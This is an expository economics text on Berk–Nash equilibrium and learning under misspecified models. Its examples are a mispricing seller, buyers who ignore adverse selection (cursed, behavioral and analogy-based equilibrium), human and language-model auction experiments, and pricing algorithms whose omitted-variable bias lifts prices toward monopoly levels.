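| Always charges 2 | 40 − 3*p* | 68 | 100 |
| Always charges 10 | from 33 − 3.1*p* to 37 − 3.5*p* | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| Charges 10 once in 36 periods | 40 − (10/3)*p* | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| *True demand* | 42 − 4*p* | 68 | 20 |

The seller loses 48 whenever it charges 10. The average loss per period is about 1.33, or 2 per cent of what it could earn.

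In equilibrium the seller's average revenue is 66.7, exactly as it expects. The seller chooses the slope that best fits its sales, and at that slope its errors about sales, multiplied by the price, average to zero. Since price times sales is revenue, its errors about revenue also average to zero. A seller that only compared its total revenue with its forecast would find nothing wrong. But it expects to sell 33.3 units at one price, where it actually sells 34, and 6.7 units at the other, where it sells 2.

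### How to measure fit

Squared error is the right measure here because the shocks are normally distributed and the seller knows their variance. The general measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcome *y* has a true probability of *Q*(*y*), and hypothesis θ gives it a probability of $Q_\theta(y)$, the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability, positive otherwise, and infinite if the hypothesis rules out an outcome that can happen. For a fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 if the hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.6, and 0.087 if it gives heads a probability of 0.3. For two normal distributions with a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between their means, so the seller minimises squared error.

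This measure is useful because it determines which hypothesis Bayes' rule favours in the long run. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. Over many observations, the log odds grow at a rate equal to the difference between the two divergences. For the coin, this difference is 0.067 per toss, so if 0.6 and 0.3 start out equally likely, the odds in favour of 0.6 are typically about 800 to 1 after a hundred tosses.

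### The definition for games

In a game, player *i* may receive a private signal *s*, then chooses an action *x* and observes a consequence *y*, such as the number of units sold. The probability of each consequence depends on the strategies σ of all the players. Write $Q^i_\sigma(y\mid s,x)$ for the true probability and $Q^i_\theta(y\mid s,x)$ for the probability under hypothesis θ. If signal *s* occurs with probability *p*(*s*), the misfit of a hypothesis is its average divergence,

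$$K_i(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_{s,x}p(s)\,\sigma_i(x\mid s)\;D\big(Q^i_\sigma(\cdot\mid s,x)\,\big\|\,Q^i_\theta(\cdot\mid s,x)\big).$$

The strategies σ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every player *i* has a belief $\mu_i$ about the hypotheses such that

1. $\sigma_i$ is a best response to $\mu_i$, and
2. $\mu_i$ gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise $K_i(\sigma,\theta)$.

The average weights each action by how often the player takes it, so a bad forecast about an unused action doesn't count against a hypothesis. But unlike in Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, the model still restricts what the player can believe about unused actions. A seller that always charges 2 must use the same line to forecast sales at 10, and that forecast makes it change its price.

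With several players, one player's error also changes what the others face. In their 2026 survey, Esponda and Pouzo describe a game by Cuimin Ba and Alice Gindin in which two overconfident partners work together. If they exert efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$, each receives an output that averages

$$(A+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2)\,r,$$

where *A* is ability and *r* is the return to effort. Suppose that both *A* and *r* equal 1 and that an effort of *x* costs 1.5*x*². With correct beliefs, each partner exerts an effort of 0.5 and gets a payoff of 1.875.

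Suppose both are convinced that *A* is 2 and have to estimate *r*. Output is lower than their supposed ability would suggest, so they conclude that effort achieves little. In the equilibrium where both do the same, they believe that *r* is about 0.61, and each exerts an effort of 0.26 and gets 1.48. A partner who changed effort while the other didn't could gain only 0.04. But each gets 0.40 less than in the Nash equilibrium, because less effort from one makes the other's effort less productive. Their forecasts of output are exactly right, since the two errors cancel out at this level of effort.

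### When the model contains the truth

A model is correctly specified if one of its hypotheses gives the true probabilities for every action. The best-fitting hypotheses then have a divergence of zero, so they are right about every action the player takes. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk–Nash equilibrium is then a self-confirming equilibrium. If the best-fitting hypotheses also agree about the actions not taken, they must all be right about those too, and the result is a Nash equilibrium.

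Suppose the seller considers all intercepts from 0 to 50 and all slopes from 0 to 5, which include the true ones. It could still always charge 10 because it believes demand is 7 − 0.5*p*. It would correctly expect to sell 2 units at that price, and would expect a price of 2 to bring in only 12. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the seller loses 48 a period, 36 times as much as in the equilibrium with the misspecified model. Although the seller considers the true demand curve, it never collects the evidence for it because it only charges 10, whereas the original seller's narrower model makes it try both prices.

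Some models look wrong but are correctly specified. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a government believes unemployment depends on inflation, when it depends on how far inflation exceeds what the public expected. For any fixed public expectation, unemployment is still a straight-line function of inflation. The government's model includes that line, so in equilibrium the government chooses the same policy as it would if it knew that expectations mattered.

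A wrong model can still lead to the right choice. Suppose a worker pays a tax of *z*²/4 on an income of *z*, so the tax rate rises with income. An effort of *x* produces an average income of *x* and costs *x*²/2, so the best effort is 2/3. A worker who thinks the tax is a fixed share of income learns the average rate, which is half the rate on the last unit earned, and exerts an effort of 0.8. A second worker thinks the tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed share of income. If shocks to income are normally distributed, this worker learns the correct rate on the last unit, which is the only feature of the tax that matters for the decision, and exerts an effort of 2/3.

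### Why an equilibrium always exists

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions, signals and outcomes has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, under mild conditions on the players' models. The equilibrium may require randomisation even when there is only one agent, as in the seller's case.

The usual proof that a Nash equilibrium exists doesn't work for Berk–Nash equilibrium. It relies on a fixed-point theorem that requires any mixture of two best responses to be a best response too. This holds when both are best responses to the same belief, but in a Berk–Nash equilibrium several hypotheses can fit the evidence equally well and support different beliefs. Suppose a player can bet on red, bet on black or take a sure payment of 0.6, and that a correct bet pays 1. Suppose also that "always red" and "always black" fit the evidence equally well. Betting on red is a best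 response to the first hypothesis and betting on black to the second. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets isn't a best response to any belief, because a player who is indifferent between them expects 0.5 from each and would rather take the 0.6.

Esponda and Pouzo avoid this problem by looking for a fixed point among beliefs instead of strategies, since any mixture of best-fitting beliefs is also a best-fitting belief. They add small random shocks to the payoffs, prove that an equilibrium exists with the shocks, and then let the shocks shrink to zero.

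One condition on models is that any hypothesis that rules out something possible must have others arbitrarily close to it that allow everything that can happen. To show why this is needed, Esponda and Pouzo describe an agent who chooses between actions A and B, which succeed with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The agent considers two hypotheses. Under "A is hopeless", A never succeeds and B succeeds with probability 3/4. Under "no difference", both succeed with probability 1/4. Suppose the payoffs make A the best choice if A is hopeless and B the best choice if there is no difference.

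If the agent always plays B, the hypothesis "A is hopeless" fits perfectly, so the agent should play A. If the agent ever plays A, the chance of a success gives that hypothesis an infinite divergence, so the agent should play B. There is therefore no equilibrium, but behaviour can settle down. After a single success with A, the agent rules out "A is hopeless" for good and plays B forever, even though that hypothesis fits the results of playing B better.

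### What learning guarantees

Esponda and Pouzo's main theorem covers players who repeat a game, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoff in the current period, again with small random shocks to payoffs. If their behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This is because once strategies stop changing, the data have stable frequencies, beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that fit those frequencies best, and the players keep best-responding to those beliefs.

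In their survey, Esponda and Pouzo point out that such players also misspecify their model by assuming that the others' strategies don't change. This assumption becomes accurate only if play converges. A player who tried to influence how the others learn would need a theory of their learning, of their theories about that player's learning, and so on without end.

The seller's price never settles, and the theorem doesn't imply that behaviour will. But the share of periods in which the seller charges 10 converges to 1/36, as the survey shows with a method that Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto developed in 2021. When the share is below 1/36, the data make 10 look like the better price, so the seller charges 10 and the share rises. When the share is above 1/36, the seller charges 2 and the share falls. The seller never randomises, and the equilibrium probability describes how often it uses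 each price in the long run.

That result assumes a seller that cares only about the current period. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack found in 2017 that a forward-looking agent may always see some benefit in experimenting, so its actions may fail to converge where a short-sighted agent's would. Berk–Nash rationalizability, which a later section covers, limits long-run behaviour even when actions don't converge.

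Learning may also never lead to some of the equilibria. The survey gives an example from Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii (2023), here with illustrative numbers. A person whose ability is either 0.3 or 0.6 chooses an effort *x* and succeeds with probability 0.3 + ability × *x*. The person underestimates the role of luck and thinks the first term is 0.2. Effort is worthwhile only for learning about ability, so someone who is certain of their ability makes no effort and learns nothing more. Certainty of either ability is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

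Suppose the person's ability is really 0.3 and they are almost certain of it. They still make a small effort of 0.1, and succeed 33 per cent of the time. They would expect to succeed 23 per cent of the time if their ability were low and 26 per cent if it were high. The results fit high ability better, so the person moves away from the correct belief. Someone who is almost certain that their ability is high sees the same pattern and becomes more certain. Frick and her co-authors show that beliefs converge to the highest ability whatever the true ability is, and that an arbitrarily small misjudgement of luck is enough to cause this.

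In 2021, Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Strack proved that learners who start with beliefs close to an equilibrium reliably settle on its action exactly when that action is the only best response to every belief that best fits the data it generates. Esponda and Pouzo showed that learning can converge to a much wider range of equilibria, but their result relies on choosing suitable starting beliefs and allowing players to make mistakes that vanish over time.

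### Computing an equilibrium

The seller's problem has two prices and can be solved by hand. In *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, Zhu and Han (2026) consider an agent in a Markov decision process, where each action brings a reward and affects which state comes next. The agent has a misspecified model of these transitions.

They describe the equilibrium with two coupled sets of linear equations. One is about what the agent expects. Let η(*x*, *a*) be the number of times that the agent expects to take action *a* in state *x*, with later times discounted by a factor β. If $\mu_0(x)$ is the probability of starting in *x*, hypothesis θ implies that

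$$\sum_a \eta(x,a)=\mu_0(x)+\beta\sum_{x',a'}Q_\theta(x\mid x',a')\,\eta(x',a').$$

Choosing η to maximise the total reward under these constraints is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The solution gives the best policy under θ. The other set of equations uses the true transition probabilities *P* to find the actual long-run frequency *d*(*x*, *a*) of each state and action:

$$\sum_a d(x,a)=\sum_{x',a'}P(x\mid x',a')\,d(x',a'),\qquad \sum_{x,a}d(x,a)=1.$$

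In an equilibrium, the same policy must produce both η and *d*, η must maximise the reward under θ, and θ must have the smallest average divergence at the frequencies *d*. Requiring a common policy makes the whole problem nonlinear, and so harder than either part alone.

Another difficulty is that a tiny change in beliefs can completely change the best policy. Zhu and Han smooth these jumps with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's reward. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(value/λ), where λ is the size of the bonus. If the seller chooses its price this way, it charges 10 in 3.3 per cent of periods when λ is 1 and in 2.8 per cent when λ is 0.1. As λ shrinks, the share approaches 1/36.

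These percentages come from holding the policy fixed while looking for the best-fitting line. Zhu and Han instead look for the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the data that its own best policy produces, so the data change with the hypothesis. For the seller, the smallest divergence comes from believing that demand is 40 − (10/3)*p* and always charging 2. But a seller that always charges 2 would find that 40 − 3*p* fits better and would raise its price. This example casts doubt on Zhu and Han's statement that the solutions to their program (without the smoothing) are equilibria.

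They also test an online algorithm that tries out hypotheses and favours those that have fitted well. In a problem with three states, they built four hypotheses by blending the true transition probabilities with 5 to 45 per cent random noise. By the end of 1,500 rounds, the algorithm was choosing the least noisy one about 82 per cent of the time. This is an easy test, because the least noisy hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does. The seller's problem is harder because its best-fitting line depends on the price it charges.

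### Would the agent notice?

One objection to Berk–Nash equilibrium is that an agent should start to doubt its model when even its best hypothesis fits badly. This is a serious problem for the seller, which expects to sell 6.7 units, give or take 1, at a price of 10 but half the time sells 2 or fewer. Under its model, the probability of sales that low is less than two in a million. Letting the seller estimate the size of the shocks doesn't help much, since average sales at that price would still be more than three standard deviations below its forecast.

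The overconfident partners have no such warning, because their forecasts of output are correct. The objection therefore applies to only some Berk–Nash equilibria. In their survey, Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that their framework assumes agents do not doubt their models. They consider this natural when an agent is unaware of its bias, but note that people often know their models are approximations.

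Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, studies players who have such doubts. Each has a set of conjectures that the feedback cannot refute, but worries that none of them is right. One way to model this worry is to value an action under conjecture *q* at

$$\min_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[\text{payoff}]+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}.$$

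The player considers every alternative *p*, including those outside the model, but gives less weight to ones far from *q*. A higher λ means more distrust.

For a seller that charges *x* and expects to sell *m* units, this formula gives a value of *xm* − λ*x*²/2. Distrust therefore lowers the value of charging 10 by 50λ and the value of charging 2 by only 2λ. Suppose the seller has always charged 2 and believes that demand is 40 − 3*p*. If λ were above 2/3, it would no longer switch to 10. It would keep charging 2, which is the right price, and its belief would fit everything it saw.

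Formenti finds that distrust can also eliminate a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise. A player randomises only when indifferent between actions, and distrust can make the player prefer the safer one. Battigalli and colleagues found that a stronger dislike of unknown odds enlarges the set of possible equilibria. This is no longer true in general when players distrust their models, but Formenti recovers the result by assuming that players observe their payoffs and by restricting how they measure the distance between conjectures.

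In Giacomo Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), an agent's distrust of its model depends on experience and fades when the model explains the data well. A seller with this kind of distrust might not stay at a price of 2, because its model would fit perfectly there and its distrust would fall until a price of 10 looked attractive again. At 10 it would sell far fewer units than expected, become distrustful and return to 2. Lanzani shows that concern about misspecification naturally leads to such cycles in behaviour.

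Another reply is that a wrong model can last if the agents who use it do well. In *Which Misspecifications Persist?* (2023), Fudenberg and Lanzani study a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions become more common. Occasionally a mutation gives a few agents a different model.

By this standard the original seller's model wouldn't survive. A mutant that also allows intercepts up to 40.1 would estimate a slope of about 3.37 from the same data, charge 2 and earn 68, while the others earn 66.7 on average.

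The outcome is different if the whole population is certain that the slope is 3.5 and considers intercepts from 33 to 40. These sellers believe that demand is 40 − 3.5*p*, so they always charge 2. They earn 68 and sell one unit more than they expect. A mutant that allows slopes from 3 to 3.5 would find that 40 − 3*p* fits their data perfectly, so it would charge 10 and earn 20. Its model would die out despite fitting the data better.

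## A buyer who ignores why the seller accepts

An owner who accepts a low offer for a used car probably knows that the car isn't worth much. The goods a buyer can get at a given price are therefore worse than average, which economists call adverse selection. A buyer that sees no link between acceptance and quality has a misspecified model, like the seller in the last section. The price it ends up offering depends on which goods it gets to inspect.

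In this example, a good is worth *v* to its seller, and *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The good is worth *v* + 0.25 to the buyer, so every trade creates a gain of 0.25. The buyer names a price *p* without knowing *v*, and the seller accepts if *v* is at most *p*. The buyer knows how often sellers accept each price, but it believes that whether a seller accepts is unrelated to *v*.

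### One wrong model, two prices

Sellers accept a price of *p* with probability *p*, and the goods they sell have an average *v* of *p*/2. A buyer with correct beliefs therefore expects a payoff of

$$p\left(\tfrac{p}{2}+0.25-p\right)=0.25p-\tfrac{p^2}{2}.$$

The derivative is 0.25 − *p*, so the best price is 0.25 and the payoff is 0.0625 − 0.03125, or about 0.0313.

Now take a buyer that ignores the link but sees the quality of all goods, traded or not, perhaps because someone publishes an inspection report on each one. It knows that *v* averages 0.5 and expects the same average from its purchases, so it expects a payoff of

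$$p(0.5+0.25-p)=0.75p-p^2.$$

The derivative, 0.75 − 2*p*, is zero at *p* = 0.375, so the buyer offers 0.375. The goods it gets have an average *v* of 0.1875, so they are worth 0.4375 to the buyer on average. It gains an average of 0.0625 per purchase and buys 37.5 per cent of the time, so its true expected payoff is 0.0234.

Finally, suppose the same buyer sees only the quality of goods it has bought. If it has been paying *p*\*, those goods have an average *v* of *p*\*/2, and the buyer thinks it would get this average at any price. It expects a payoff of

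$$p\left(\tfrac{p^*}{2}+0.25-p\right),$$

which is highest at *p* = *p*\*/4 + 0.125. In equilibrium the buyer has no reason to change its price, so *p* = *p*\*. This gives ¾*p*\* = 0.125, or a price of 1/6. The true payoff is 1/6 × (1/12 + 1/4 − 1/6) = 1/36, or about 0.0278.

| Buyer | Price | Average *v* it expects to get | Average *v* it gets | Payoff it expects | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
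| Has correct beliefs | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
| Ignores the link, sees all goods | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1406 | 0.0234 |
| Ignores the link, sees only its purchases | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |

The buyer that sees all goods loses 25 per cent of its best possible payoff, while the buyer that sees only its purchases loses 11 per cent. Less information leads to a better decision here, but this depends on how much the goods are worth to the buyer. If they were worth *v* + 0.5, a buyer that saw all of them would choose exactly the right price.

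### Two errors in opposite directions

A buyer that ignores the link and sees all goods overestimates the quality of what it will get, which raises its offer. It also fails to realise that a higher price would attract better goods, which lowers its offer. In the example the overestimate has the larger effect, so the buyer offers too much.

A buyer that sees only the goods it buys is right about their quality at the price it pays but wrong about quality at other prices, so it offers too little. If *g* is the gain from trade, the correct price is *g* (for *g* up to 1), and this buyer pays 2*g*/3, which is always lower. A buyer that sees all goods pays 0.25 + *g*/2, which is too high if *g* is below 0.5 and too low if *g* is above 0.5.

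Learning can even lead away from the correct price. Suppose the buyer starts at the correct price, 0.25, and sets each new price based on the goods it bought at the previous one. Its first purchases have an average *v* of 0.125, so it lowers its price to 0.1875. It then gets worse goods and lowers its price to 0.172, and the price keeps falling towards 0.167.

The buyer's beliefs also affect how much is traded. With correct beliefs, the buyer gets 25 per cent of the goods, although trading all of them would be efficient. The buyer that sees all goods gets 37.5 per cent, so its error harms the buyer but raises the total gain from trade. The buyer that sees only its purchases gets 16.7 per cent. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, found that naive players make adverse selection worse, contrary to the earlier literature.

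### Cursed, behavioral and analogy-based equilibrium

Economists had already developed separate equilibrium concepts for these buyers. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced cursed equilibrium in 2005. The name refers to the winner's curse in auctions for something worth the same to everyone, such as an oil field. Bidders estimate its value differently, and the winner is likely to have estimated too high.

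In a fully cursed equilibrium, each player knows how often the others take each action and how likely each state of the world is, given the player's own information. But the player treats the two as independent. If θ is the state and *a* is what the others do, a cursed player chooses *x* to maximise

$$\sum_{\theta,a}P(\theta)\,P(a)\,u(x,a,\theta),$$

whereas a player with correct beliefs would use *P*(*a* | θ) instead of *P*(*a*). The price of 0.375 is the fully cursed equilibrium of the example. Eyster and Rabin also allow players to be partly cursed, with a weight χ on the cursed calculation and 1 − χ on the correct one. The buyer then offers (0.25 + 0.5χ)/(1 + χ), which is 0.333 when χ is one half.

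Behavioral equilibrium, which Esponda introduced in 2008, gives the price of 0.167. Its players also ignore what other players' actions reveal, but their beliefs about quality must match the sample their own behaviour produces. The buyer's price determines which goods it sees, and the buyer bases its price on those goods.

In Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, also from 2005, players can partly understand the link. Each player groups situations into classes, learns only how the others behave on average in each class, and assumes that they behave this way in every situation in that class.

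For example, the buyer might divide goods into a lower half, with *v* up to 0.5, and an upper half. At a price below 0.5, it knows that no seller of an upper-half good accepts and that sellers of lower-half goods accept with probability 2*p*. The average *v* in the lower half is 0.25, so the buyer expects

$$0.5\times 2p\times(0.25+0.25-p)=p(0.5-p).$$

This is highest at 0.25, which happens to be the correct price, although the buyer expects twice the payoff it gets. With three equal classes instead of two, the best price appears to be 0.208. A finer classification can therefore lead to a worse decision, though the price approaches 0.25 as the number of classes grows.

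Esponda and Pouzo show that all three concepts are cases of Berk–Nash equilibrium, with its best-fitting hypotheses. In their trading example, the seller names an asking price *a*, and trade takes place if the buyer's price is at least as high. Every hypothesis in the buyer's model treats *a* and the good's value *v* to the buyer as independent, with probabilities $Q_A(a)$ and $Q_V(v)$. If *P* is the true joint distribution and the buyer always sees both numbers, the misfit of a hypothesis splits into three parts:

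$$D(P\,\|\,Q_AQ_V)=D(P_A\,\|\,Q_A)+D(P_V\,\|\,Q_V)+D(P\,\|\,P_AP_V).$$

The first two parts are zero when the hypothesis has the right frequencies for asking prices and for values. The last part measures how strongly prices and values are related, and is the same for every hypothesis in the model. The buyer therefore learns both frequencies correctly but never learns how prices and values are related, and so ends up with the cursed buyer's belief.

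More generally, Esponda and Pouzo consider players who see the state and everyone's actions after each round, but assume that the two are independent within each class. They prove that the Berk–Nash equilibria are then the same as the analogy-based expectation equilibria. Fully cursed equilibrium is the special case in which a player's classes match its information. The buyer knows nothing about an individual good, so it puts all goods in one class. If the buyer sees the value only when it buys, the same model gives a naive version of behavioral equilibrium.

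### Would experience correct the buyer?

A buyer that sees all goods has plenty of evidence against its model. At a price of 0.375, it gets all the goods with a *v* below that price and no others. Its purchases have an average *v* of 0.1875, but it expected 0.5.

A buyer that sees the quality only of what it buys gets the quality it expects. If it also sees whether sellers accept, but not their asking prices, nothing it observes contradicts its beliefs, so it is in a self-confirming equilibrium. It would have to try another price to find its mistake. At a price of 0.3, for example, its purchases would have an average *v* of 0.15 instead of 0.083.

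Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, ask why players with enough experience to know how others behave would not notice such a costly mistake. They cite Drew Fudenberg's 2006 argument that the winner's curse is real but not an equilibrium phenomenon, because it usually weakens with experience. But experience doesn't always carry over. In a 1989 experiment, construction managers who bid for contracts professionally did no better than students.

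Cohen and Li therefore propose a concept that keeps the error but doesn't require players to predict one another correctly. They start with all actions, remove any that is not a cursed response to any belief about what the others might do, and repeat this with the actions that remain. In the example, accepting any price above *v* is clearly best for the seller. A cursed buyer that knows this and knows the distribution of *v* will offer 0.375 the first time it trades. The price of 0.167 is more plausible for a buyer that has learned about quality from many of its own purchases.

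### Experiments with people

Charles Holt and Roger Sherman tested a similar situation in 1994, and Cohen and Li reanalyse the results. Subjects made an offer for a company worth *v* to its owner and 1.5*v* to them. A computer played the owner and accepted any offer of at least *v*. All values of *v* in a stated range were equally likely, and each of the three treatments used a different range.

The table compares the subjects' bids with the predictions for each kind of buyer. The last column follows the same steps as the example, which give a bid of 1.4 times the lowest possible value.

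| Range of *v* | Correct bid | Cursed bid | Observed bids | Bid after learning only from purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | above 3.56 | 2.10 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | below 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | close to 2.00 | 1.40 |

Subjects bid too much in one treatment and too little in another, as cursed equilibrium predicts. This pattern is better evidence for cursed equilibrium than overbidding alone, which could just mean that people like to win. The theory that buyers learn from their purchases fits the bids much less well, but the instructions gave subjects the range of values, so they had no need to learn it from purchases.

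The error may not come from a false belief about the seller. In 2009, Gary Charness and Dan Levin replaced the seller with a card that the subject turned over, and people still overbid. The overbidding largely disappeared in a simpler version that presented the decision as a choice between lotteries, so that subjects no longer had to work out what would happen in each case. Cohen and Li also cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues, in which subjects bid against computer players that copied the subjects' own past behaviour. The results count against the idea that cursed bidders hold false beliefs about how others act. If the difficulty lies in the reasoning, presenting the choice more clearly may help more than providing more data.

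An auction experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel (1997) shows how slowly bidders can learn from experience. Each of two bidders saw their own number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. A cursed bidder who sees *x* adds the average of the other number and bids *x* + 2.5, while the symmetric Nash equilibrium bid is 2*x*. Inexperienced subjects bid about 1.13*x* + 2.64, which is statistically indistinguishable from the cursed bid. Experienced subjects bid about 1.34*x* + 1.99. When *x* was 1, the Nash bid was 2, but experience reduced the average bid only from 3.77 to 3.33.

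Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, studied how people learn from selected data. Subjects made repeated choices under uncertainty. The information their choices produced was useful but biased, because it depended on factors they couldn't see. They had enough data to correct for the bias if they understood it. Among subjects who settled on a threshold, the average threshold was 2.29 with selection and 1.90 in a treatment without it. For all subjects, the averages at round 100 were 2.26 and 1.88. Almost nobody corrected for selection optimally, but Esponda and Vespa found that simple rules of thumb led subjects to correct for part of it. Real buyers may therefore fall between the naive buyer and the one with correct beliefs.

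### Experiments with language models

Language models also lose money in auctions of this kind. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, bid for a prize worth the same unknown amount to each of them. Each copy saw a noisy estimate of the value, and the highest bidder won. The table shows the winner's average profit.

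| Number of bidders | Winner pays own bid | Winner pays second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | −2.83 |

Losses that grow with the number of bidders are typical of the winner's curse, but here they seem too large for cursed reasoning alone to explain. Shah and colleagues describe common-value auctions in which the prize is equally likely to be worth any value from 20 to 29, and each bidder's estimate is off by up to 20 in either direction. If the auctions in the table used these numbers, the average winning bid with seven bidders was about 30, more than the prize could be worth. A cursed bidder would still account for the stated range and bid no more than the prize's expected value given its own estimate. With seven such bidders, the winner would lose at most about 0.9 on average. GPT-4o therefore probably made a more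 basic error by relying too much on its noisy estimate.

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, bid almost perfectly in sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew its own value. Shah and colleagues found that even this model made substantial errors in common-value auctions. They ran each auction once without feedback, so these results show how models bid on a first attempt, not how they would bid after learning from feedback. In a separate test over 15 rounds with feedback, GPT-4o's bidding didn't improve.

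*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports simulations of up to 16 rounds with GPT-5.1, in markets where an expert seller knows better than the customer which service the customer needs. Customers took part more often than in comparable experiments with people, and fraud was more polarised. The simulations mainly test whether sellers exploit their knowledge, whereas the buyer in this section misjudges what a seller's acceptance reveals. Neither experiment soundly tests whether a language model that learns only from its own purchases would end up offering too little.

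## Pricing algorithms that leave out the rival

The seller that charged 2 or 10 had the market to itself. Most sellers have competitors whose prices affect how much they sell. Suppose that two firms sell similar products and have no costs. If firm 1 charges $p_1$ and firm 2 charges $p_2$, firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = 12 - 2p_1 + p_2$$

units. Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Each firm's software records its own price and sales, fits a straight line to them, and charges the price that would earn the most if the line were right. It allows for any straight line, but its model is still misspecified because it leaves out the rival's price.

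A firm that knew the formula would charge (12 + $p_2$)/4 in response to a rival's price of $p_2$. In the only Nash equilibrium, both firms charge 4 and earn 32 each. If they set their prices jointly, as a monopolist would, each would charge 6 and earn 36.

### Prices that never change

Suppose both firms always charge 5, so each sells 7 units. Every line through that point, including 14 − 1.4*p*, fits the data perfectly. If a firm believes this line, it expects to earn *p*(14 − 1.4*p*), which is highest at a price of 5, so it has no reason to change its price.

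The same construction works for any pair of prices at which both firms sell something. A firm that charges *p* and sells *q* has no reason to change its price if it believes that raising it by 1 would reduce its sales by *q*/*p* units. Both firms could keep charging 2 because they think customers are very sensitive to price, or 10 because they think customers barely respond to it. These are self-confirming equilibria because the firms never try another price, so they never learn how their sales actually respond.

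### Price tests that move together

Now suppose each firm keeps testing small changes around its usual price. In a given period, firm 1 charges $e_1$ more than usual and firm 2 charges $e_2$ more. These changes average zero, vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ. Firm 1's sales then differ from their average by $-2e_1 + e_2$, so the slope of its fitted line is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(-2e_1+e_2,\;e_1)}{\mathrm{Var}(e_1)} = -2+\rho.$$

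Raising the firm's price by 1 reduces its sales by 2 units, but the firm estimates a reduction of 2 − ρ. When its price is higher by 1, the rival's price is higher by ρ on average, which adds ρ units to the firm's sales. The firm can't see the rival's price, so it attributes these extra sales to its own price. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

The fitted line passes through the firm's average price and sales, and each firm sells 12 − *p* when both charge *p*. Revenue is highest where sales equal the price times the estimated loss per unit of price, so

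$$12-p=(2-\rho)\,p,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{12}{3-\rho}.$$

| Correlation of price tests | Estimated loss of sales per unit of price | Price | Profit of each firm | Most a firm could gain by changing its price alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 34.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 |

Apart from the small tests, each row is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. With a correlation of 1, each firm measures what happens when both prices rise together, which is what a monopolist would want to know. This mistake raises the firms' profits, and their customers pay 50 per cent more than in the Nash equilibrium.

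The firms' data don't show the error either. The variance of sales around the fitted line is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of the price tests. If the tests are perfectly correlated, the line fits every observation even though its slope is half the true one. The slope is right when the tests are uncorrelated, but the rival's tests then scatter the sales around the line.

Firms that re-estimate repeatedly approach these prices. Firms that charge *p* in one round charge (12 + (1 − ρ)*p*)/(4 − 2ρ) in the next. With a correlation of 0.5, firms that start at 4 move to 4.67, then to 4.78, and approach 4.8.

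### Why independent firms might run correlated tests

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, prove a general version of this result for any number of sellers and for demand that need not be linear. Each seller tests small price changes in batches, fits a line to the latest batch, and moves its usual price part of the way towards the best price on that line. If a seller doesn't see any rival's price, its bias depends on the covariance between its own tests and each rival's, divided by the variance of its own tests, a ratio that equals ρ in the duopoly.

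The resulting prices form a conjectural variations equilibrium, a concept that goes back to the economist Arthur Bowley in 1924. Each seller in such an equilibrium chooses its best price assuming that rivals' prices will move in a fixed proportion to its own. Critics often object that this proportion is just a guess about the sellers' psychology. Light and Wang's sellers, who may not even know who their rivals are, make no assumption about rivals' prices, but their biased estimates lead them to act as if they did.

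Suppose each firm alternates between a lower and a higher test price. The proportion is then the probability that the rival charges its higher price when the firm charges its own higher price, minus the probability that the rival charges its higher price when the firm charges its lower one. If these probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent, the proportion is 0.5 and the duopoly price is 4.8.

Light and Wang give several reasons why firms that never communicate might test prices at the same time. Amazon limits how often sellers' software can send it requests, which encourages sellers to change prices in batches at regular times. Many sellers use the same repricing services, some of which reset prices at night. Holiday sales move many prices at once, and a sudden change in demand can lead many programs to start testing again.

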